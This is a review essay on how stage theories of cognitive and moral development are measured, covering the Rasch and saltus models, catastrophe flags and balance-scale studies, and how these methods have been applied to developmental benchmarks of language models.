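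One of the tests also contains an error. To compare the last two steps, the appendix adds covariance terms that it should subtract, which roughly doubles the standard error. Correcting this raises the t-value from 0.79 to about 1.55, which is still not significant but is much less reassuring. The step from formal to systematic was about 0.3 logits smaller than the step before it.

The argument for equal spacing is that every transition between stages follows the same sequence of steps. This seems to me a weak reason to expect equal difficulty, since the same steps could easily take more effort with more complicated material.

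### Gaps between questions and gaps between people

The participants in the laundry study had abilities all along the scale, from about -6 to 6 logits, with few empty rows. Quite a few were in the middle of an order's cluster of questions, where someone who has partly mastered that order and gets half its questions right would be. So the gaps between clusters of questions don't mean that people jump across them.

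However, the four tallest bars of participants fall exactly in the four gaps. A person lands in a gap by solving nearly everything up to one order and almost nothing above it, which is what the theory predicts for someone settled at a stage. Commons and colleagues analysed only the questions and did not discuss this pattern, which may be the most interesting in the data. People who stopped answering at the end of a block would produce the same four bars, so the blank answers matter here too.

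The study also tested each person only once, so it can't show how anyone moves from one stage to the next. In *Stage-Related Properties of Cognitive Development* (1971), John Flavell, a psychologist who did much to introduce Piaget's work to English-speaking readers, argued that the abilities belonging to a stage usually emerge gradually, and that most of them are still maturing after the stage has supposedly ended. If so, a person could first succeed at an order years before succeeding at it reliably.

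### Spurts in moral reasoning

The main reply to Flavell comes from interviews about moral dilemmas. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who extended Piaget's stages to moral reasoning, asked people questions such as whether a boy should refuse to give his father the money he has saved. In *The Shape of Development* (2005), Theo Dawson (then Dawson-Tunik), Commons, Mark Wilson and Kurt Fischer pooled such interviews with 747 people aged 5 to 86. They scored the answers for hierarchical complexity and analysed the scores with the Rasch model. Six levels appeared in the expected order, and the results suggested that people develop in spurts between levels and plateau at each one. This pattern was much the same in childhood and adulthood.

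This evidence avoids some weaknesses of the laundry study. Participants had to construct their own arguments, and no template made answers to questions at the same level alike. But the scorers had to place each answer at a level or in transition between two, so the scoring categories could have produced some of the steps. The spurts are also inferred from how performances spread along the scale. To see a spurt directly, researchers would have to interview the same people often enough to catch one in progress.

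The evidence for the sequence alone is stronger. The Defining Issues Test, which grew out of Kohlberg's theory, asks people to rank statements typical of different stages by their importance to six stories. *Stages of moral judgment development* reports a statistical analysis of 55,319 completed tests, in which the order of the stages fitted the theory well. The test covers Kohlberg's stages, not Commons's orders, and it asks people to recognize good arguments, which is easier than producing them. Still, the sample is almost five hundred times as large as the laundry study's.

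### Why do different scoring systems agree?

Kohlberg's scorers match each answer to similar arguments in a manual. Scorers of hierarchical complexity look at how abstract the concepts are and how the speaker connects them. If the two methods give the same results, they may be measuring something real rather than an artifact of either method.

Domain-general and domain-specific scoring methods agree closely. Dawson, Xie and Wilson (2003), in *Domain-general and domain-specific developmental assessments*, compared the two because they suspected that manuals built from a limited number of cases favour particular content. Across 378 moral interviews, the scores correlated at 0.92 after correction for random measurement error. In another comparison, Dawson used three scoring systems on three interviews, about moral dilemmas, good education and the good life, and found corrected correlations of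 0.90 to 0.97.

However, high correlations are easy to get in samples like these. The 378 people were between 5 and 86 years old, and almost any two abilities that improve during childhood will correlate across such a range. Vocabulary is an obvious alternative explanation. People with more education use more abstract words and build longer arguments, and both could raise their scores under either system. Dawson and Wilson's computer program, which estimates a text's level from its words, shows how much of the score vocabulary can predict. Defenders of the stages can reply that new words often name new concepts, so vocabulary should rise with complexity. To separate vocabulary from complexity, researchers would need to compare people of the same age and education with equally large vocabularies.

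The systems also all draw on Piaget's work. In *Layers of Structure*, which the Jean Piaget Society published in 2001, Dawson attributes their agreement to a "core structure" that they all detect, whether or not their manuals mention it. But she also describes how Kohlberg revised his scoring over decades. Early versions relied more on philosophical ideas and did not fit how people developed, and later versions came closer to Piaget's analysis. Some of the agreement may therefore exist because researchers with similar expectations adjusted their methods until the results made sense.

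The two systems agree less at the lower orders. Dawson and a colleague used both to score 637 interviews. From the formal order up, the two scores were within half an order of each other 84% to 89% of the time, but at the concrete and abstract orders this fell to 50% to 61%. Dawson blames Kohlberg's lower stages. She has a good case, because Kohlberg's youngest participants were already 10, so he had little material from children who reasoned at those levels, and other researchers had also found problems with his early stages. Whichever system is at fault, the comparison offers little support for the lower orders.

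### How consistent are the raters?

*Layers of Structure* also reports a study in which Dawson asked eight expert raters to think aloud while scoring up to 42 statements. Six used the complexity rules, and two used Kohlberg's system and a related one for ideas about the good life. Raters from the two groups agreed within one order 97.6% of the time. This is a loose standard, because the complexity scale had only eleven points from primary to metasystematic, in steps of half an order. Someone guessing at random would come within one order of a rating in the middle of the scale 5 times out of 11. Within half an order, the two groups agreed 71.4% of the time, and the worst pair agreed 42% of the time. Raters trained in the same system did somewhat better, at about 79%.

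Even these figures may be too high. Dawson questioned the raters while they worked and acknowledges that this probably influenced some scores. She also noticed that some of the most experienced raters had become "lazy" about analysing structure and relied on features that usually go with a given stage. Raters who do this are likely to miss a speaker who parrots a sophisticated concept without understanding it, which complexity scoring can in theory catch.

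How good the agreement looks depends on the statistic, as shown by a dispute over STAGES, a neighbouring scale of ego development, which concerns how people understand themselves and others. *A Response to "An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System"* (Murray, 2023) defends STAGES against a critic who wanted 85% exact agreement with an older scoring method, a standard it clearly failed to meet. Murray prefers weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, and by that standard the agreement was "very strong". Partial credit is reasonable for deciding whether two scales measure roughly the same thing, but it is less reassuring for anyone who needs to know whether a particular person has reached a particular stage.

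Many of these studies come from people with a stake in the result. Commons invented the MHC, and Dawson's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as founder and director of Lectica and president of a second testing company. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and developers are often the only people willing to do such laborious work. Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the field. Stein and Heikkinen, who have both published with Dawson, reviewed existing developmental measures in *Models, Metrics, and Measurement in Developmental Psychology* and found a "conspicuous lack of psychometric rigor" in some of the most popular ones. Another contributor to the journal Integral Review urged the field to stop going straight to consumers to avoid peer review.

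### Is one scale enough?

A single scale assumes that the important differences between people lie along one line. Thomas Jordan, a Swedish researcher on adult development, doubts this, especially for the later stages. In *Deconstructing Developmental Constructs* (Jordan and Murray, 2020), a published email exchange, he accepts that cognitive complexity and ego development go together fairly well at lower and middle stages, but he thinks they can separate later. One person may handle very complex ideas but have little ability to observe their own thoughts and emotions, and the opposite may be true of another.

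Murray answers that statistical analyses of ego development tests have repeatedly found only one underlying factor. But he acknowledges that scorers apply the same rules to every item and don't record separate skills, so the analyses can't find differences that the scoring has already removed. The same concern applies to hierarchical complexity, where scorers look for one property in every text. Murray also argues that real tasks always mix many skills, so dividing them into "critical thinking" or "self-reflection" may be just as artificial as combining them. Jordan agrees that the question needs data, and says the few existing studies are small and have methodological problems.

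Reasoning also develops unevenly across subject areas, which was a problem for Piaget's theory. *Final Report on Activities Supported by Department of Energy Grant No. DE-FG02-02ER63397* (Marquez and Stillings, 2005) describes research by Dawson at Hampshire College that included interviews with about 90 young people about energy. Ideas about energy developed in the sequence that complexity theory predicts. But a comparison of two kinds of relativism found that children began to treat moral obligations as relative as early as age 5, and came to think of knowledge about reality that way only much later.

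According to Jordan and Murray, this unevenness is no problem for Commons, who expects it, or for Dawson, who regards the idea of a general "center of gravity" as a mistake. But allowing for it means the theory predicts less. Someone's success with formal-order laundry problems is little evidence of whether they can reason at the formal order about politics. Researchers can still test the narrower claim that, within one subject, people shouldn't solve a higher-order task while consistently failing the lower-order tasks it coordinates.

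### The highest orders

The evidence so far concerns the middle of the scale. The laundry test covers five of the sixteen orders and stops at systematic (11), and the moral interviews add metasystematic (12). In 2001 Dawson still described orders 13 and 14 as hypothetical. After examining more than 50 task sequences, Commons and colleagues say they are "very confident" that no further orders lie between the ones they list. But they base that confidence on analysing tasks, and no comparable set of test results shows how difficult the top orders are or whether gaps separate them.

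Jordan's doubts are also greatest about the top stages. Researchers often publish tables that line up these stages across different theories. Jordan calls it completely misleading to match Commons's paradigmatic and cross-paradigmatic stages with the highest stages of ego development. Murray, who has published such tables himself, agrees that they are misleading. For now, a claim that someone reasons at order 13 or above depends on an expert's reading of their work, with no measured scale of difficulty to check it against.

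## What pattern in test results would reveal a reorganization?

A reorganization should narrow the difficulty gap between items for the people who have gone through it, which the Rasch model does not allow. Even a wide gap cannot reveal a reorganization by itself, because it measures a difference between the questions, not a change in the people who answer them.

In *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation for a Psychometric Model of Discontinuous Development*, Mislevy and Wilson (1992) explain that standard models of this kind can describe learning only if it is smooth and the gain is the same size in logits for every question. If some questions improve far more than others, a Rasch analysis shows only that those questions fit the model badly. Test developers often drop such questions, which in this case would remove the evidence of a reorganization.

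### The saltus model

Mark Wilson, the psychometrician who later worked with Dawson on scoring texts, published a model for this problem in 1989. He called it saltus, Latin for "leap". It adds one term to the Rasch model:

logit P = ability - difficulty + shift

The shift depends on the person's stage and the question's class. The researcher sorts the questions into classes beforehand, for example into component items, which each test one lower action alone, and coordination items, which require coordinating several such actions. For people at the lower stage, the shift is zero. For people at the higher stage, all the coordination items become easier by the same amount, while the difficulty of the component items doesn't change.

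Suppose a learner has an ability of 0, the component items have a difficulty of -1 and the coordination items have a difficulty of 1.5. The learner could then improve in two ways:

| | Component item | Coordination item |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 73% | 18% |
| After ability rises by 2.5 | 97% | 73% |
| After a stage shift of 2.5 | 73% | 73% |

The coordination score is 73% either way, so a test of only hard questions could not distinguish these two learners. Easy questions can, because general improvement should raise the score on them to 97%, while a pure reorganization should leave it at 73%.

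This method only works if the easy component items leave room for improvement. If the learner had started at 97% on them, a general gain of 2.5 logits would have raised its score to 99.8%, and distinguishing that from no change would take hundreds of questions. Developers using this method on a strong language model therefore need component items that the model sometimes gets wrong.

Nobody knows in advance which stage a person has reached, so the model infers it. According to *The Saltus Model*, a short 2004 description that Wilson helped with, the analysis estimates the difficulty of the questions at each stage, the share of people at each stage, and the average and spread of their abilities. An algorithm holds some of these numbers fixed while it updates the others, and repeats this until they stabilize. It then calculates the probability that each person is at each stage.

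On a test with ten questions of each kind and the difficulties above, someone at the lower stage who gets 14 right should have about nine component items and five coordination items right. A score of seven on each is about 20 times as likely at the higher stage, using the ability that fits best at each stage. Nine and five is about 7 times as likely at the lower stage. Eight and six is about equally likely at either stage, so a short test will leave some people unclassified.

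Saltus also has fewer parameters than a more general mixture model, which assumes that the test-takers come from several hidden groups and may estimate a separate difficulty for every question in every group. For 40 questions and two groups, that makes about 80 difficulties, while Saltus needs 40 difficulties and a single shift. However, the researcher must sort the questions into classes correctly beforehand, and every question in a class must shift by the same amount.

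Andreas Demetriou, a developmental psychologist, applied the model to adolescents in *The functional and developmental organization of cognitive developmental sequences* (2006). The study tested 629 people aged 12 to 18 on categorical, quantitative, spatial, causal and propositional reasoning. Saltus and a cluster analysis indicated five successive levels of difficulty that resembled stages. An ordinary Rasch analysis found the same test highly reliable and equally valid for girls and boys and for two types of school. These results are compatible because each of those groups contains people at several stages, so a shift between stages need not appear as a difference between girls and boys. But the study compared people of different ages instead of following them over time, so it is better evidence that the levels exist than of how people move between them.

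### What hidden groups can and cannot show

Statistical models for detecting hidden groups will often find some. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for detecting questions that work differently for different people, warns that two groups may differ only in ability while every question works the same way for both. The two groups would then be clusters on one ordinary Rasch scale, with no shift. Even when the questions do work differently, the analysis cannot establish why. The groups might have different response styles or have understood the questions differently.

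The number of groups is also uncertain. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) cautions that the groups need not be distinct populations, since the analysis infers them from the same answers it is used to explain. If many questions work a little differently for different people, the model may fit these small differences with extra groups and so exaggerate how varied the population is.

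For language models, the most worrying false alarm is memorization. If a model's training data contained the coordination items but not the component items, its scores could show the saltus pattern without any reorganization, and the statistics cannot rule this out.

### When a better rule makes a question harder

Memorization is less likely to explain a reversal, where progress makes someone worse at certain questions. The best-known examples come from the balance scale task. A child sees a beam with blocks on either side and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products.

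The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children go through four rules. With Rule I, they look only at the number of blocks. With Rule II, they also consider distance, but only when the numbers are equal. With Rule III, they consider both every time and guess when the two point in opposite directions. With Rule IV, they multiply. Other researchers later found children who add the number of blocks to the distance instead. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, list the percentage of correct answers each rule should produce, including these:

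| Type of question | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of blocks differs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the distance differs | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| They conflict, greater distance wins | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| They conflict, more blocks win | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

The last row contains the reversal. With three blocks at distance 2 on the left and one block at distance 5 on the right, the products are 6 and 5, so the left side goes down. A child using Rule I gets this right because three is more than one. A child using Rule III notices that the right side has the greater distance, has no way to weigh this against the number of blocks, and guesses. A child who adds gets 5 on the left and 6 on the right, and so always picks the wrong side.

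On a test with equal numbers of these four types, the total score would rise from 50% under Rule I to 75% under Rule II, then fall to 67% under Rule III. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the child had got worse.

In the Rasch model, greater ability always raises the chance of answering each question correctly, so a gain in ability can't produce this fall. Saltus can describe it with a negative shift. For example, a drop from 95% to 33% at unchanged ability is a shift of about -3.6 logits. *The Saltus Model* includes a real case in which four questions were harder for the more able group because their extra knowledge led them to use a wrong method.

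Reversals are strong evidence only if the researcher predicts which questions will get harder for the model. Language models can also lose ability on old tasks when developers fine-tune them on new ones, and this alone could explain an unexpected drop.

### Two clusters with few people in between

If children switch from one rule to another, few should be halfway between the two. *It's a Catastrophe!* (Visser and Speekenbrink, 2014) examined how 779 participants did on four questions where only the distance differed. Participants who use Rule I get all four wrong, and those who use more advanced rules get all four right.

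| Questions right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 202 | 30 | 31 | 67 | 449 |
| Average age | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 13.1 |

The overall success rate was 67%. With that chance for everyone on every question, about 228 people would have got exactly two right and only 9 would have got none. A two-group model fitted much better, with 69% of participants succeeding 95% of the time and the other 31% succeeding 5% of the time. This model also fitted clearly better than one in which the chance of success rose smoothly with age.

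Age is a weak rival explanation, though, because children of the same age differ a lot. A wide enough smooth spread of ability could also produce two clusters of scores, since most people would get either all or none of four nearly identical questions right. But to produce these numbers, the spread would need a standard deviation of about 8 logits. The middle 95% of participants would then cover more than 30 logits, while everyone in the laundry study fitted into about 12, so two groups are the more natural explanation.

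Hofman and colleagues analysed the same 779 people's answers to a larger set of questions and found nine groups. Six matched recognizable rules, including Rules I, II and IV and the addition rule. The other three were hard to interpret. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* notes that studies of this kind usually find Siegler's Rules I, II and IV as separate groups but often find only a variant of Rule III.

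The rules were mostly absent when Hofman and colleagues studied an online version of the task, in which children had twenty seconds per question, learned at once whether they were right, and won or lost points. An analysis of 566 of these children found four groups, none of which matched Rule I, II or IV. In most groups, success depended on how far apart the two products were, which should not matter to someone following a rule. A child's group depended on practice rather than age.

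The online children were younger on average, so the two samples are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that performance on the same task can look rule-based under calm conditions and like a gradual weighing of cues under time pressure with feedback. AI developers often change test conditions, for example by limiting how long a model may reason before it answers, so they should expect apparent stages to appear and disappear in the same way.

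### The flags of catastrophe theory

Two clusters show that there are two ways of behaving, but not how anyone gets from one to the other. Two Dutch psychologists, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar, turned to catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems in which a small, smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden change in behaviour. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, use its simplest two-factor case, the cusp. The behaviour X settles where

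X³ - aX - b = 0

Suppose a = 3 and b rises slowly from -3. X rises gradually from about -2.1 to -1 as b approaches 2. When b reaches 2, the lower solution vanishes and X jumps from -1 to 2. If b then falls, X stays on the upper branch until b reaches -2, where it drops from 1 to -2. Whenever b is between -2 and 2, X can have either of two stable values, depending on its earlier values.

Van der Maas and Molenaar applied this to a version of Piaget's clay test in which someone pours liquid into a glass of a different shape. They proposed that two factors govern the answer: how misleading the liquid looks, and the child's cognitive capacity. When both are strong, a child may be stuck in the wrong answer or settled in the right one. The theory then predicts eight signs, or "flags", of a transition:

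| Flag | What a tester would see |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A large change in score after a small change in conditions |
| Bimodality | Two clusters of scores |
| Inaccessibility | Almost no scores between the clusters |
| Hysteresis | Switching up and switching back at different points |
| Divergence | Nearly identical learners who end up far apart |
| Anomalous variance | Unusually inconsistent answers around the transition |
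| Divergence of linear response | Large swings after a small disturbance |
| Critical slowing down | Slow recovery from a disturbance |

Van der Maas and Molenaar consider sudden jumps and bimodality weak evidence, because a process that speeds up for a while can produce both. They give much more weight to hysteresis and anomalous variance. Anomalous variance is close to the temporary drop in stability that Fischer and Bullock recommended looking for.

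They also criticize saltus, which they group with models in which ability and difficulty alone determine the chance of success. That seems a little unfair, since in saltus the chance also depends on the person's stage. But saltus does describe only how the stages differ, not the jump between them.

Van der Maas and Molenaar had 101 children take a computer test of the liquid problem 11 times over seven months to catch jumps as they happened. Twenty-four children showed a sharp rise in correct strategies. When the researchers lined up these children's results at the moment of change, a simple step described them far better than a steady climb. But this alignment favours a step, because it makes even a noisy gradual rise look more abrupt. Also, three quarters of the children showed no such rise during those months.

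### Can gradual learning raise the same flags?

In *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001), Brenda Jansen and van der Maas tested 314 children for hysteresis. They gave the children a series of balance-scale questions with the same number of blocks on each side, in which the difference in distance first grew and then shrank. A child who starts with Rule I says that the beam will balance. As the difference grows, the child may switch to the right answer and keep it (a sudden jump), or switch back later, at a smaller difference than the one that prompted the first switch (hysteresis).

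Schapiro and McClelland report in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* that only 7 children showed hysteresis and 26 showed a sudden jump. Another 11 switched back at exactly the same difference at which they had first switched, as one would expect if they noticed large differences more easily than small ones. In a control series where only the colour of the blocks changed, 9 children showed a "jump", so perhaps a third of the 26 jumps had nothing to do with distance.

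Schapiro and McClelland then tried to reproduce these results with a tiny neural network that learned about balance scales through many small adjustments. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, had already run catastrophe tests on an earlier version of the network and criticized it for lacking the flags found in children. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network shift its attention between number and distance during a test. With these changes, the network showed all four flags that Jansen and van der Maas had found: bimodality, inaccessibility, hysteresis and sudden jumps. Hysteresis appeared in 2.0% of test sessions, compared with 2.2% of children, and sudden jumps in 5.2%, compared with 8.3%.

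The network does not match the children perfectly. Among children who began at the level of Rule I and improved during the experiment, 43% went straight to a score typical of Rule II or higher, while only 11% of such improvements in the network were that large. Some children may have discovered a rule. But the network still shows that hysteresis, supposedly one of the decisive flags, can come from a system that changes only gradually.

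It also shows that a reorganization need not be sudden. The network gradually came to use distance in a way it had not before. The flags test how abrupt a change is, while the saltus pattern tests whether the change is confined to questions that require coordination. A slow rise on coordination items with no change on component items could still be a reorganization, and a sudden rise on everything could just come from a large batch of new training data. People who monitor AI systems have reason to care about both properties, but they need to measure them separately.

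### When the test-takers are language models

Saltus treats the people at each stage as a random sample from a normal distribution. This simplification is reasonable for schoolchildren but poor for language models, because few developers build them, their training data overlap, and many public models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from each household, and they use a formula to calculate the effective sample size. Suppose a study includes 1,000 models, in 20 families of 50, and results within a family correlate at 0.8. The effective sample size is then 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.8), or about 25. An analysis that treats all 1,000 models as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of its conclusions about how many groups there are and how they differ.

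Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, extended the Rasch model to 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method has no stages. It places models and questions on a two-dimensional map, and subtracts the distance between them from the logit:

logit P = ability - difficulty - distance

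A model therefore does better on the questions close to it than its overall ability suggests. If some models had learned a new way of combining facts, they might cluster around the questions that require it.

Luo and colleagues found a more mundane pattern, in which questions close together on the map often had the same correct answer. For instance, the 250 questions of a navigation task split into two separate clouds, one with the 145 questions whose answer was "No" and the other with the 105 whose answer was "Yes". Two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, differed by only four right answers on a 250-question task about humorous misspellings of names. But one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

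These preferences can greatly affect rankings. Two models' totals differed by just 14 questions out of 5,761, and removing the estimated effect of answer preferences moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, scoring the option's letter produced stronger grouping by correct answer than scoring its full text.

A saltus analysis could easily mistake such a preference for a stage. If most coordination items had the answer "No", a model that developed a habit of saying "No" would seem to have reorganized. Test designers can prevent this by balancing the correct answers across both kinds of question, or by using open-ended questions instead of multiple choice.

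Checkpoints avoid some of these problems, because they all come from one model and a developer can test them far more often than van der Maas and Molenaar could test children. But each checkpoint inherits nearly everything from the one before, so a hundred checkpoints of one model shouldn't be counted as a hundred independent test-takers. Schapiro and McClelland ran 1,680 test sessions on 30 separately trained networks in their simulation, and their statistical tests correctly treated each network, rather than each session, as the independent unit.

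Rijmen, De Boeck and van der Maas present a model for repeated testing in *An IRT Model with a Parameter-Driven Process for Change*. It combines a Rasch-type model with a hidden Markov process, in which a learner has some probability of moving from one unobserved state to another between tests. Saltus is a special case of this model. They applied it to data from an experiment on how children come to understand that quantities stay the same. It would suit a series of checkpoints better than ordinary saltus, which doesn't model change over time.

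For a single model, a large number of questions can partly make up for the lack of test-takers. Suppose a developer gives two checkpoints 400 component items and 400 coordination items, all independent and equally hard within each kind. If the coordination score rises from 18% to 73% while the component score stays at 73%, the estimated shift is 2.5 logits with a standard error of about 0.23, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The real uncertainty would be larger if the questions were built from a shared template, as in the laundry study.

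Researchers cannot learn whether other models would change in the same way by asking one model more questions. They need separate training runs, which they can afford for small models but rarely for the largest ones. A new ability may appear first in only one or two systems, and Hofman and colleagues warn that even in studies of people, estimates for a group of about 20 have large standard errors. A statistical search for groups across all public models is therefore likely to miss the first model that reaches a new stage. Testers would do better to compare that model with its own earlier checkpoints.

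## What have developmental tests of language models found so far?

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, answered written versions of Piaget's tasks about as well as a 20-year-old. Newer models complete sentences about everyday conflicts in ways that raters associate with mature adults. Neither result is good evidence of reorganization, because the researchers compared different finished models instead of following one model through its training, and a model can do well on many of these tests by imitating what people have already written.

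### Piaget's tasks in writing

In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Piaget's theory to develop 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities. They gave samples of the questions to people aged 6 to 20 and got 207 completed questionnaires. They discarded those that took less than ten minutes, which left 141. They used four fifths of these to fit a formula that converts scores into an age, and held back the rest (about 28 people) to check it. In that group, estimated and actual age correlated at 0.94.

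These are the scores of two models and of adults, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Piaget's stage | Ability | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Constancy of objects | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Sensorimotor | Early representation | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Preoperational | Use of symbols | 91 | 96 | 96 |
| Preoperational | Empathy | 86 | 90 | 84 |
| Concrete | Conservation | 66 | 90 | 98 |
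| Concrete | Induction | 64 | 79 | 92 |
| Concrete | Reversibility | 61 | 79 | 92 |
| Formal | Deduction | 28 | 99 | 100 |
| Formal | Propositional logic | 49 | 61 | 82 |
| Formal | Planning | 7 | 59 | 96 |

The formula gave scores of 16.1 years for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20.0 for GPT-4 and 21.5 for the adults. OPT 6.7B, an older model from Meta, scored 6.5. All these models are more than three years old, so the scores are out of date. Working back from the published results, a perfect score corresponds to about 23 years and pure guessing to almost 4, so newer models couldn't show much progress on this scale.

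A single age also hides differences between abilities. GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated as a 16-year-old even though it did barely better than chance on planning. Some of the early questions don't test what Piaget studied. One asks for the colour of snow, which is a stored fact. Another asks whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth. Piaget studied this in babies by watching whether they searched for a hidden object, but answering the written question requires understanding language.

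The deduction questions come closer to testing reorganization. In one, Anna is angry, the angry one is a swan, and the swan likes cats, so Anna likes cats. The facts are arbitrary, so the model has to combine them rather than recall the answer. The score rose from 28 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 99 for GPT-4, by far the largest difference in the table. But GPT-3.5-Turbo already scored above 90 on the three easiest abilities, so a general improvement could have raised those scores only slightly. OpenAI also hasn't published how it trained GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can rule out that it was trained on similar puzzles.

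Wang and colleagues also tried to show that later abilities depend on earlier ones. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo to imagine being a child under two who, according to Piaget, does not yet understand that objects persist. Its scores then fell on tests of other abilities too, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's abilities build on each other as a child's do. A simpler explanation is that the model was imitating a toddler, including a toddler's inability to do mathematics. This would require only a rough knowledge of what Piaget's theory says about toddlers, which the model could have learned from its training text.

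### Hard tasks before easy ones

In CogLM, the models generally did worse on the later stages, as people do. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, found the opposite. They tested 12 abilities, also arranged by Piaget's stages, in 230 models that process images as well as text. OpenAI's o1, which had the highest average, scored 98% on tool use, a late ability, but only 57% on understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. People scored 92% and 88%, respectively. Larger models were better mainly on the late abilities, and they were worse at seeing a scene from someone else's position.

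*CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand other people's thoughts and feelings, found a similar reversal. Many models were nearly as good as humans at emotional reasoning that children acquire late, but failed the most basic questions about what someone likes. Even the leading models did unusually badly on a task about the link between seeing and knowing, which children typically master early.

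These results don't refute the MHC. It predicts that nobody will solve a task while consistently failing the lower tasks it coordinates, but a question about choosing a tool doesn't coordinate questions about hidden objects. Children just learn one before the other. The results show that the age at which children acquire an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, possibly because people rarely write down what every toddler knows, so training text contains few examples of it.

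Li and colleagues also found a good way to detect stored answers. They made 45 pairs of questions with the same wording, in which a change to the picture reversed the correct answer. For example, the original picture could show a bridge that only looks narrower in the distance, and the altered one a bridge that really does get narrower. Someone who understands perspective should get both right. Almost no model did equally well on the original and altered pictures, and some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered ones.

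### Completing sentences like an adult

Another recent test concerns adult development. The psychologist Robert Kegan described five stages in how people make sense of their experience. At Stage 3, a person's views depend heavily on what others expect. At Stage 4, they judge those expectations by their own system of values, and at Stage 5 they can step back from that system and weigh it against other systems.

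In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) wrote the Developmental Sentence Completion Test to elicit text that raters can place on this scale. It has 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken..." and "If I am asked to compromise...". They gave it to 29 models released since early 2023, without assigning them a persona.

Newer and larger models got higher ratings. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were rated at Stage 3, most of the recent large models at Stage 4 or between 4 and 5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at Stage 5. The large models averaged 3.97 and the small ones 3.55. A regression on release date, size class and their interaction explained about 70% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.698).

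However, all 29 ratings came from one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also rated its own answers. How much the ratings mean depends on how well models can rate such texts. In a first check, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote answers for 23 imaginary people whose stages came from published descriptions, and twelve models then tried to recover the stages. Three of them, including Gemini, got all 138 sets of answers right. Two human raters, who rated a third of the same material, matched the intended stage only 65% of the time, though they were never more than half a stage off. It's odd that models recognized human development better than people did. Perhaps the models share a textbook idea of what each stage sounds like, which Gemini wrote into the answers and the others recognized.

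The second check used answers from 83 real people. The model-based ratings agreed exactly with the human ones in 46% of cases, and were within half a stage in 83%. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy because the participants were so similar. At least two of the three human raters agreed on 75 people, and 63 of those were at Stage 3, Stage 4 or in between. Rating everyone "between 3 and 4" would therefore have been within half a stage for 84% of the 75. The models did pick up some real differences, since their agreement with the human ratings was better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.49). The human raters also often disagreed with each other, and were unanimous on only 23 people.

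The ratings also depend on style. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the lowest rating, Stage 2, because it answered with single words such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate", even though the instructions asked for the first thought that came to mind and allowed one-word answers. In another comparison, 69 participants had their usual chatbot estimate their stage from past conversations. These estimates averaged 4.15, while human ratings of the same people's questionnaires averaged 3.67. That difference, which comes from using different texts and rating methods, is slightly larger than the one between large and small models.

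Xiao and colleagues caution that the stages describe the text a model produces, not the model itself. That leaves a plausible but modest finding that newer models write longer or more reflective answers to questions about personal conflicts.

### Can a model imitate a high stage?

A more serious objection to tests of this kind is that models may have learned how people at high stages talk without learning to reason as they do. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, call this "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including Kohlberg's best-known one, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Other models then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages.

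| Kohlberg's stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6 | 86% | about 20% |

Model size made little difference. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17, and all 13 averages were between 5 and 6. If the stages measured something that models build up gradually, small models should score well below large ones. The results make more sense if even a small model can learn to write about human dignity and universal principles. Text density and grammatical complexity were the strongest predictors of a high rating, which also suggests that the raters rewarded style.

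Kasat and colleagues consider imitation a hypothesis, and some of their evidence for it is weak. They found that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices more typical of Stage 3 or 4. But Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices, and someone can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it at almost any stage. They also attribute the high-stage language to post-training, and report that a Qwen model tuned for programming, which had less training in moral language, scored lower. But their table gives that model 5.33, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and a general Qwen model of similar size (5.00). No human checked the ratings. The three judge models gave similar averages, but they may still have disagreed on individual answers.

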